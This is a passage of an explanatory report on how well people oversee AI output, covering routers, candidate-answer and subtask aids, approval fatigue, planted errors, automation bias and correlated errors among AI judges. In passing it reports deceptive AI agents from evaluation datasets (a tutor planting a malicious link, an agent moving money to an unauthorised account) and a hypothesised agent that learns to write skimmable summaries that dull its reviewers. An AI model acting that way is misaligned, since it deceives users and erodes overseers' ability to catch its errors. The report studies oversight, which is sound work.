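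Even good discrimination would not be enough, because routing depends on whether people would do better than the AI, and the AI's confidence is at best a guide to its own accuracy. The table shows the AI's average confidence, after calibration, for each outcome in the earlier study.

| Who was right | Questions | Mean AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
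| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on questions that nobody could answer. A threshold low enough to keep most of the AI's correct answers would therefore send people mainly those questions. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have gained only 0.6 points. On the low-confidence questions, people's majority vote scored 35.2% and the AI scored 37.7%, so people lacked the advantage over the AI that had made routing work for fact-checking.

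Agreement between repeated answers can also miss errors, because a model can make the same mistake every time. On the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet's unanimous wrong answers prevented 39 corrections that the raters would have made.

### Other ways to choose the cases

If a model's reports about itself are unreliable, its internal activity might be more informative. Shi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internals they could read. They trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from that activity whether an answer was right, and fine-tuned copies of the model to make the same prediction from its reasoning and answer. None of the probes or fine-tuned models consistently beat the better single source across the datasets.

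One of the fine-tuned estimators sent 96% of the household-robot questions and 87% of a set of factual lookups to people. Sending the lookups to people was mostly right, since they scored 80.4% on them and this model scored 7.9%. But a manager could make the same choice once for the whole dataset, so a router is worth having only if it can distinguish between cases of the same kind.

Another probe was trained on past results to predict directly whether a person would do better than the AI on a question, before the AI had answered it. It sent 95.8% of the roughly 3,100 questions to people, which produced only 13 more correct answers than sending people all of them would have.

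The attempt closest to designing around human strengths used written rules. Xu and colleagues had found patterns in the disagreements in their data. For example, people noticed when an AI tutor was coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues put such patterns into instructions for a language model that chose who should answer each question. On average, this router scored about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It gained 4.6 points on a lie-detection dataset and lost 6.9 on the cultural questions.

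The rules may have failed because some of the patterns were based on around a dozen cases per dataset, or because strengths on one set of tasks don't carry over to another. The router also applied the rules inconsistently. Adding worked examples to its instructions changed its choice of who should answer 20 of 54 logic puzzles, which it described as mechanical work under one version of the instructions and as formal reasoning under the other.

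Learning to defer, a separate line of research, trains the router on records of when the AI and the human were each right. Most of these methods assume that the human's accuracy stays fixed, but two recent papers try to account for changes in it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) gives the router the person's accumulated workload and curves for how accuracy falls with fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) has the router track the expert's recent accuracy, without assuming any particular pattern of change. Both papers report better results than standard methods, the second on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech.

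Tracking a reviewer's recent record requires prompt feedback on each decision, which code review rarely provides except on planted errors. These methods also address changes in the reviewer over time, whereas the routers above failed mainly because they couldn't predict which questions people would get right.

### Showing several candidate answers

When a router sends a hard case to a person, an assistant can still help. Top-N assistance is a form of verdict assistance that shows the reviewer the AI's N most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The alternatives are meant to help the reviewer notice when the AI's top answer is wrong.

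Xu and colleagues showed raters two candidate answers on the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident. The accuracy of individual ratings rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. With majority voting, the number of correct questions rose only from 43 to 47, so voting had already provided part of the benefit.

Most of the improvement came on the 46 questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = 0.006). On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not significant. This isn't overreliance by the test that Bridgers proposed, because people did no worse with the AI than without it on the questions it got wrong, though the researchers call it overreliance. The AI gave people correct answers to adopt but did little to help them catch errors. Even on questions it got wrong, people adopted its suggestions 61% of the time.

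Shi and colleagues changed the design in response to such problems. They showed three candidates from Sonnet in random order, so that raters couldn't just take the top one, and hid the model's confidence. They used the aid on every question instead of only the hard ones. The table compares unassisted committees with this design and with a version of subtask delegation that used Gemini. The accuracies on questions the AI got right and the last two rows are derived from the published figures.

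| | Unassisted, against Sonnet | Three candidates from Sonnet | Unassisted, against Gemini | Delegation with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Where the AI was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Perfect router | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

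Overall accuracy hardly changed, but committees with either aid corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Delegation raised overall accuracy by 2 points but cut 5 points from the accuracy a perfect router could achieve, so the raters were right more often but less useful as a check on the AI.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether candidate answers do harm when the AI is wrong. One reason may be that the earlier study tested only low-confidence questions. When the AI was wrong on these, unassisted people were right 19.3% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The later study also included the AI's confident mistakes, many of which people had caught when working alone.

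Listing a correct alternative rarely helped the raters. In the lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate picked the right one. They couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top one, so they weren't deferring to a ranking. Either the explanation for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or these cases mislead both people and models.

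In one of these cases, persuasion is the likelier explanation. An AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who saw the candidates gave Sonnet's answer, that the report was deceptive, after reading an explanation that the agent was trying to obscure its reasons. They were less confident than the unassisted raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the case to a person, and showing that person the candidates would have led them to repeat an error they would otherwise have corrected.

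The effects varied widely between datasets. Unassisted raters did badly on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, and both aids raised accuracy there by more than 30 points. On factual lookups, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant had no web search on that dataset, although the version of Sonnet used for comparison did. The loss therefore comes from a poorly informed assistant advising people who were doing well alone, and may not extend to fact-checking in general.

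These comparisons between conditions are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in separate studies over the same month, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot questions, the unassisted group had only 11 raters, compared with 21 for candidate answers and 43 for delegation, so a few unusually careful people could have made the unassisted group look better. Still, accuracy in cases where the AI was wrong fell by about 15 points with each aid, and Jain and colleagues had found a similar fall after showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The aids probably do lower accuracy in these cases, but the size of the effect is less certain.

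### Splitting a case into subtasks

Subtask delegation is meant to use people only where the AI needs help. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them all, and gave its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could comment on the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The table gives the majority-vote results on the low-confidence questions.

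| Questions | People alone | Delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lookups | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 13 of 46 | 12 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| Deception | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

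Delegation did best on questions that split into independent parts. For example, to find a politician who took office in the same year as two other events, someone can look up each date separately and then combine them. People answered nearly half of the subtasks in these lookups. They answered almost none with the long stories, so the improvement over unassisted people there came from the AI, and delegation only matched the AI's score.

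The science questions required people to weigh several constraints together. On some, the AI answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked for no human help, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

On deception, delegation produced the wrong answer in every case, although unassisted people had been right on about half. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model split the job of judging this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. No subtask was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so nobody had to consider that question. Random guessing would have been right about half the time on these yes-or-no cases, so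 the combined answers probably often failed to address the question at all.

The same could happen with the payment change. An AI might ask whether the service still saves the identifier, whether it now stores the processor's reference number, and whether the tests pass. It would correctly answer yes to all three and ask the reviewer nothing. The reviewer would miss the fault at the availability stage of review, because none of the three subtasks covers the retry rule.

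Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model first state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. On SHADE-Arena, committees using the new version scored 71.7%, compared with about 61% for unassisted committees. The change may have worked, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so the raters may just have been adopting its answers.

On the cultural questions, the AI had already filled in an answer for 96% of subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had no blank subtask to complete. The method was meant to collect human judgement on the uncertain parts, but it ended up asking people to approve the AI's reasoning step by step.

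The subtasks could also push raters towards a conclusion. In one comparison of two replies to a user, the subtasks asked which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and which was better overall. Gemini had filled in the same reply for both, so the subtasks mostly restated one opinion, though they looked like careful deliberation. All three assisted raters chose Gemini's preferred reply. Three unassisted raters had chosen the other one, as had the person in the original conversation.

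### Assistance that nobody fitted to the raters

Neither study chose its aids by finding out where raters fail. Candidate answers are a general-purpose aid, and raters saw the same display for lie detection, trivia and robot safety. Delegation targets the AI's weaknesses rather than the raters', since people receive the subtasks on which the model is unsure, whether or not they are good at them. Shi and colleagues based their changes on earlier failures, which is a step towards diagnosis, but those were mainly failures of the aids. The poor results are therefore evidence against generic assistance, but much weaker evidence against aids built for a known bottleneck.

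Targeted assistance still has a harder standard to meet. An aid for the payments reviewer should raise accuracy on the changes that the AI reviewer gets wrong, or at least not lower it. A trial should also include changes that the AI confidently gets wrong. Routing by confidence keeps these from reaching people, so a trial run only on routed cases would miss them.

A diagnosis of where overseers succeed and fail could also guide which cases they are given. If interviews and planted errors showed that payments engineers reliably catch retry faults, the company could send them every change that touches a call to the card processor, however confident the AI is. Shi and colleagues' tests of written rules suggest that such patterns may not carry over to other work. But those rules came from a few cases and were applied to eight unrelated datasets, whereas this rule would cover a single service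 and software could apply it consistently. The company could check the rule by planting retry faults and comparing how many the engineers and the AI each catch.

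## Attention and effort when review is repeated

A payments engineer who catches every retry fault in a test may still miss one at work because, by the fortieth change of the afternoon, they have stopped reading. This can happen even though they know what to look for and the evidence is on the screen.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Permission prompts for coding agents are a nearly pure example of this failure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command before it ran. Almost all such prompts concern something harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

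Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

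The decline is better evidence of failing attention than the low average is. A tester who approved the command may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have thought nothing in a test environment needed protecting. But people don't forget within a session what a command does. If testers who read the prompt were as likely to recognise and reject the danger late in a session as early, the share who read it must have fallen by about 70%.

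Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, though, because 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it. Some had probably learned to click through such prompts long before the study. The decline from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between the testers in the early and late groups. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report whether its timing was random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the late group.

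The testers may have been less careful because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the result to argue for replacing the human check with an automated one. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often an engineer protecting a live database would stop a dangerous command. But even an engineer four times as likely as the testers to stop one would let nearly half through.

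In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The fact that people switch the prompts off is stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule broad enough to let almost any command run.

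### Why people stop looking

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps arriving without consequence. A permission prompt is such a signal, and approving it is immediately rewarding because the agent resumes work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent is usually also its overseer. This means the person who should interrupt the task usually wants it finished. They add that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking mid-task.

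In visual search, the rarity of a target itself makes people more likely to miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from its surroundings (lower sensitivity), or because they want more evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, and had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Professional searchers showed no reliable difference from novices. For example, if the people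 who missed 7% of common targets also raised false alarms on 5% of the empty displays (an invented figure), and their misses rose to 30% with no change in sensitivity, their false alarms would drop to about 0.5%.

A stricter criterion is partly a sensible response. If a share p of changes is faulty, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should reject a change when

P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

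If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful and half of all changes are faulty, the reviewer should reject a change as soon as the evidence points even slightly towards a fault. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, the reviewer should reject a change only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely with a fault as without one. When faults are this rare, letting doubtful changes through is wrong only if misses do far more harm than false alarms. They probably do in the payment example, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of an engineer's time and a miss means customers are charged twice. But a reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible, regardless of the harm they do, will drift towards approving everything.

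People also inspect fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Inspecting fewer objects lowers both hits and false alarms, so in the scores it can look like a stricter criterion for reporting a target. A permission prompt contains only one command, so inspecting less means not reading that command.

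The laboratory figures may overstate the effect on people who review AI output. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, which code reviewers seldom do. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which often means that weak results went unpublished. But the figures could also understate the effect, because targets appeared in 2 to 5% of displays in most of the experiments, and serious faults may well be much rarer.

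The third cause is the price of checking. Careful reading is worth its cost c if

p × g × L > c,

where p is the chance that the command is dangerous, g is how much careful reading raises the chance of stopping it, and L is the loss if it runs. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that a glance stops 10% of dangerous commands and careful reading 90%, and that careful reading takes 28 seconds longer. It then pays only when the loss would exceed 28 / (0.0001 × 0.8) = 350,000 seconds, or about 97 hours of work. A deleted scratch file doesn't come near that, and a deleted customer database goes well beyond it. If the same prompt appears for both, users who skim are making a reasonable choice on most prompts and a terrible one on a few.

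### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of permission prompts for single commands. This suggests that people do engage when they are reviewing something large enough to have an opinion about. A plan describes what the agent is going to do and why, while a single command may make no sense without the commands before it.

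However, the two percentages measure different things. People reject plans because they prefer another approach, the agent misunderstood the request, or they changed their minds, and few of those plans would have done any harm. Nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans, so we don't know how many people would have caught one.

One predictable advantage of larger units is that they make errors less rare. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and a person reviews commands in batches of 50, about 5% of the batches contain a harmful one. The evidence on rare targets suggests that a reviewer should object more readily at 5% than at 0.1%. Batching should therefore help reviewers take each decision seriously, but they then have to find one harmful command among 50, so it is worthwhile only if the batch is arranged so that people can search it.

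A plan can also leave out the fault. The agent in the payment example might propose to "store the processor's reference number with each payment", and a careful engineer would agree, because the danger is in the order of two operations, which the plan leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do. If people review only plans, someone or something still has to check that the work matches them.

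Mitchell and colleagues propose several versions of this remedy. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all of its changes together, or an organisation could define in advance which actions need approval and let the rest run. They tested neither. The inequality above gives some support to the second, since it reserves human attention for actions where L is large, although a rule written in advance protects only against dangers its writer thought of.

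### Planted errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can make them more common by planting some. Many countries require airports to do this. A system called threat image projection adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take more training.

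Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only when they inserted bursts of displays with frequent targets and told people how they had done, which also raised false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on the ordinary displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and after each answer a red circle showed where it was. With these added, students found more of the Ts in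 the ordinary displays, and their false-alarm rate stayed at about 2% or less.

Later experiments showed that the benefit is narrow. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. When every planted target was a T, students got better at detecting Ts but not Os. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, planting targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% and cut the share that their eyes never landed on from 17.8% to 12.5%. The students inspected no more items in total, but found more targets because they had learned to look first at shapes resembling the target planted most often.

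This is a serious limit for code review. If a company plants retry faults, its reviewers will probably look for retry faults and check currency conversion no more than before, or even less. The company would have to plant many kinds of fault and keep adding new ones. The limit may be less severe for code than for letters, because people can search code for a category like "anything that changes when we save data", but Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting works for broad categories.

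They recommend feedback on the planted targets, although the benefit for a frequently planted target appeared without it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, but that was feedback on every case, which almost always confirms that nothing was there. Giving feedback only on planted errors reminds people that errors exist. An interface that congratulated reviewers on each sound change they approved would probably do harm.

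Raising the apparent fault rate from one in 1,000 to about 5% would take about 50 planted faults for every 1,000 real changes, giving reviewers about 5% more to read. The planted faults must never take effect. One way to ensure this, used in Anthropic's experiment, is to alter the text of a prompt but not the command behind it.

Evidence from real screening is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection improved detection compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data on the system are classified in the United States, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

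Planted errors also measure whether a reviewer is still paying attention, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break or a different task when they miss them. The measurement is rough for a single reviewer. Someone who catches 80% of planted errors on average and gets ten a month will, by chance, catch six or fewer in about one month out of eight. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance and that a manager could use them for other purposes.

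### Cheaper checks

Making each check quicker directly reduces the extra reading time in the inequality. If a better prompt cut that time from 28 seconds to three, careful reading would be worthwhile for any loss above about ten hours of work, down from 97. A prompt for a command that discards changes might show that 37 edited files have no saved copy, which users would otherwise have to look up themselves. Anthropic already gives its automated checker this kind of information, including whether there is unsaved work, before the checker rules on a command that might destroy it.

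The nearest test of the idea is Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which selected quotations helped new raters and a list of search results did not. But those raters were already trying to answer the question. The flight planners who never opened the map of winds show that even one click can keep people from looking at information, so it has to be in the prompt itself. People could also grow used to seeing it there. If a line about unsaved files reads "0" on the first 200 prompts, they may not read it on the next one, which is an argument for showing the line only when the number isn't zero.

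### Forming a view first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step to the interface that makes people think for themselves, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) prompted much of the interest in using it with AI. The paper reported that such steps can reduce overreliance, but a recent medical experiment had much less encouraging results.

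Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had written its advice themselves and made it right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

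Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and classifying first did not prevent the decline. In the last block, people who had classified first scored 52%, and those who had seen the advice first scored 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but this is weak evidence that requiring people to classify first does harm. With 24 people in each group and scores that varied widely, a simple t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.09.

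The most informative result is the first answers of the group that classified before seeing the advice. The accuracy of those answers didn't decline significantly over the four blocks, so these people kept listening and were right about as often as before. They then gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. The forcing step had kept them making an effort, but they failed later, at the judgement stage. Their confidence in their own answers also fell as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine.

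Nobody told the participants which answers were right, so their main clue that the AI was failing was how often they disagreed with it. Someone who is right on 80% of recordings would agree with the AI on about seven of the first ten, between five and six of the next ten, and only two of the last ten. The early decline would be hard to distinguish from chance, but eight disagreements out of ten should stand out. In that last block, the researchers had even paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without a prompt, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

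An AI that is wrong every time is an unusual malfunction, and the participants could not examine a patient or consult anyone. The trial also provides little evidence about people who have stopped paying attention, since reviewing 40 recordings with a break halfway is not a long shift. It is still evidence against assuming that people will defend a view once they have formed it. When there is a disagreement, it might be better for an interface to prompt a further check, such as sending the case to a second person, than to ask the same person to choose again.

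Forcing also takes a lot of effort for routine approvals. A developer who had to predict each command before seeing it would probably soon switch the feature off. Mitchell and colleagues, who propose the technique among others, acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Forcing fits a few consequential decisions a day much better than a few hundred small ones.

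### Training and warnings

Another approach is to teach people about the AI's weaknesses and trust them to stay alert. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations.

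Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points for reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18 points for whether their first-choice diagnosis was correct. These are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, or about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for diagnosis.

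The course evidently did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that the second group didn't get, rather than from bad advice that misled them.

Later work in the same line of research studied reminders at the moment of decision. Lahore University of Management Sciences' randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, began in January 2026 with a planned enrolment of 50 participants. It tests a two-part nudge in which physicians see a figure for the AI's general accuracy, then a colour-coded confidence signal for each recommendation.

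Earlier results suggest caution about both parts. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters over-relied on the AI even when the display labelled its confidence as low. The heart-sound trial suggests that a general accuracy figure can backfire if the system later gets worse, because people remember the figure after it stops being true. A colour is quick to read, but people may stop noticing it if it is green on nearly every case, and it will make the AI's confident mistakes harder to catch if it is green on those.

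### Loss of skill

Attention can recover after a night's sleep, but people who always work with AI may gradually lose the ability to judge without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The better a machine performs, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it occasionally fails.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and make the strong claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their evidence is uneven. It includes people's own accounts of finding it hard to stay engaged, reviews of students who rely on AI, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures whether someone who supervises an agent for a year gets worse at catching its errors. A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited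 by Schlicker and colleagues, comes closer. It concerns the risk that endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. But endoscopists perform the procedure themselves, and without random assignment, lost skill is hard to separate from other changes over the same period.

Review can also build skill, as it seems to have done for the fact-checkers whose unaided accuracy rose with practice. This may be because they had to reach an answer on every sentence, whereas someone who just clicks "approve" 200 times a day doesn't practice judging the work. If this is right, passive approval puts a reviewer's skill at risk, but a reviewer who regularly has to work something out may keep it.

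Mitchell and colleagues' main proposal here is that overseers should regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, enforcing breaks, and sharing long sessions among several people. They want organisations to stop setting output targets that penalise careful review, and to not let anyone who benefits from an approval be the one to give it. These proposals come from a position paper that doesn't test any of them.

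Some of these measures are better supported than others. If Anthropic's 17% and 5% figures reflect fatigue and not a difference between fast and slow testers, breaks should help, but at best they would return people to 17%. Assigning approval decisions to people who do not benefit from approving addresses a conflict of interest that no display can remove. Unaided practice is the hardest measure to judge because it takes time every week, and the loss of skill it is meant to prevent might take years to show.

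Companies may also have to protect their models from tired reviewers. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed what training on hurried approval can do, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the effect could reinforce itself. An agent trained this way might learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less attentive. They present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed agent. As a precaution, companies could exclude from the training data any approval from a session in which the reviewer had just missed a planted error.

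## When it is better to automate the judgement

Breaks, planted errors and better prompts are meant to keep people useful at a step they do badly. A company could automate the step instead. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers stopped 13.6% of them and an automated classifier stopped 89%. The classifier's rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands in all, so the testers caught about 5% of its misses. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Helping the testers catch more would have added very little, since even a better prompt that tripled the number of classifier misses they caught would have raised the share to only 90.7%.

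Automated judges can also be cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested classifiers that give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. One made about 5,000 judgements in 29 seconds for six cents.

Anthropic's comparison counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the comparison doesn't cover subtler cases. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built to find its weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and they may read more carefully there than the testers did.

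### The condition for keeping a person

Suppose an AI judges first and a person can overrule it. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that the person spoils a right one. The person raises accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × d, or c / d > (1 − e) / e.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99%, the ratio rises to 99, so a reviewer who corrects 30% of the AI's errors can spoil no more than 0.3% of its right answers. As the AI improves, a reviewer whose own performance hasn't changed can therefore start to introduce more errors than they correct. Where a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm, the company should weight the errors corrected and the errors introduced by the harm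 they do, which lowers the ratio the reviewer must reach.

The condition applies to the cases the person sees. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences where its confidence was low, so a rater needed a ratio of just 1.5 on those sentences. But the company has to identify such cases beforehand, and on most other tasks the routers could not do so. Shi and colleagues show that even with perfect selection, the gain over the better of the two judges can't exceed the smaller of the opportunity (cases only the person gets right) and the risk (cases only the AI gets right).

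### Shared blind spots

An AI judge may fail on the same cases as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

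Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects this correlation to oversight. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Recent measurements of ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, are high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on 400 test pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, two judges that each err on 8% of cases would both be wrong on 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge would be right on about 40% of the cases the first got wrong, instead of 92%. The 0.56 figure could be too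 high, because some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which every accurate judge would appear to get wrong.

Larger panels of AI judges don't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The corresponding figure for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never all give the same wrong answer. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so any reading that models share and most people reject counts as a shared error.

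The usual precaution is to choose a judge from another company, but this seems to help little. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Passing doubtful cases to another AI has the same problem. In Rao and Callison-Burch's simulation, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the right answers.

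AI models are somewhat more likely to share errors with each other than with people. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and AI models, compared with 0.60 between those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On their test questions, a router that always made the best choice between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

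This is evidence for keeping people involved somewhere. It supports having a person review every case only if that person catches the errors the models share, and Anthropic's testers caught almost none of the classifier's misses. A router that relies on disagreement between two models also misses shared errors, because the models agree on those cases. A careful audit of cases that both models accepted would uncover them.

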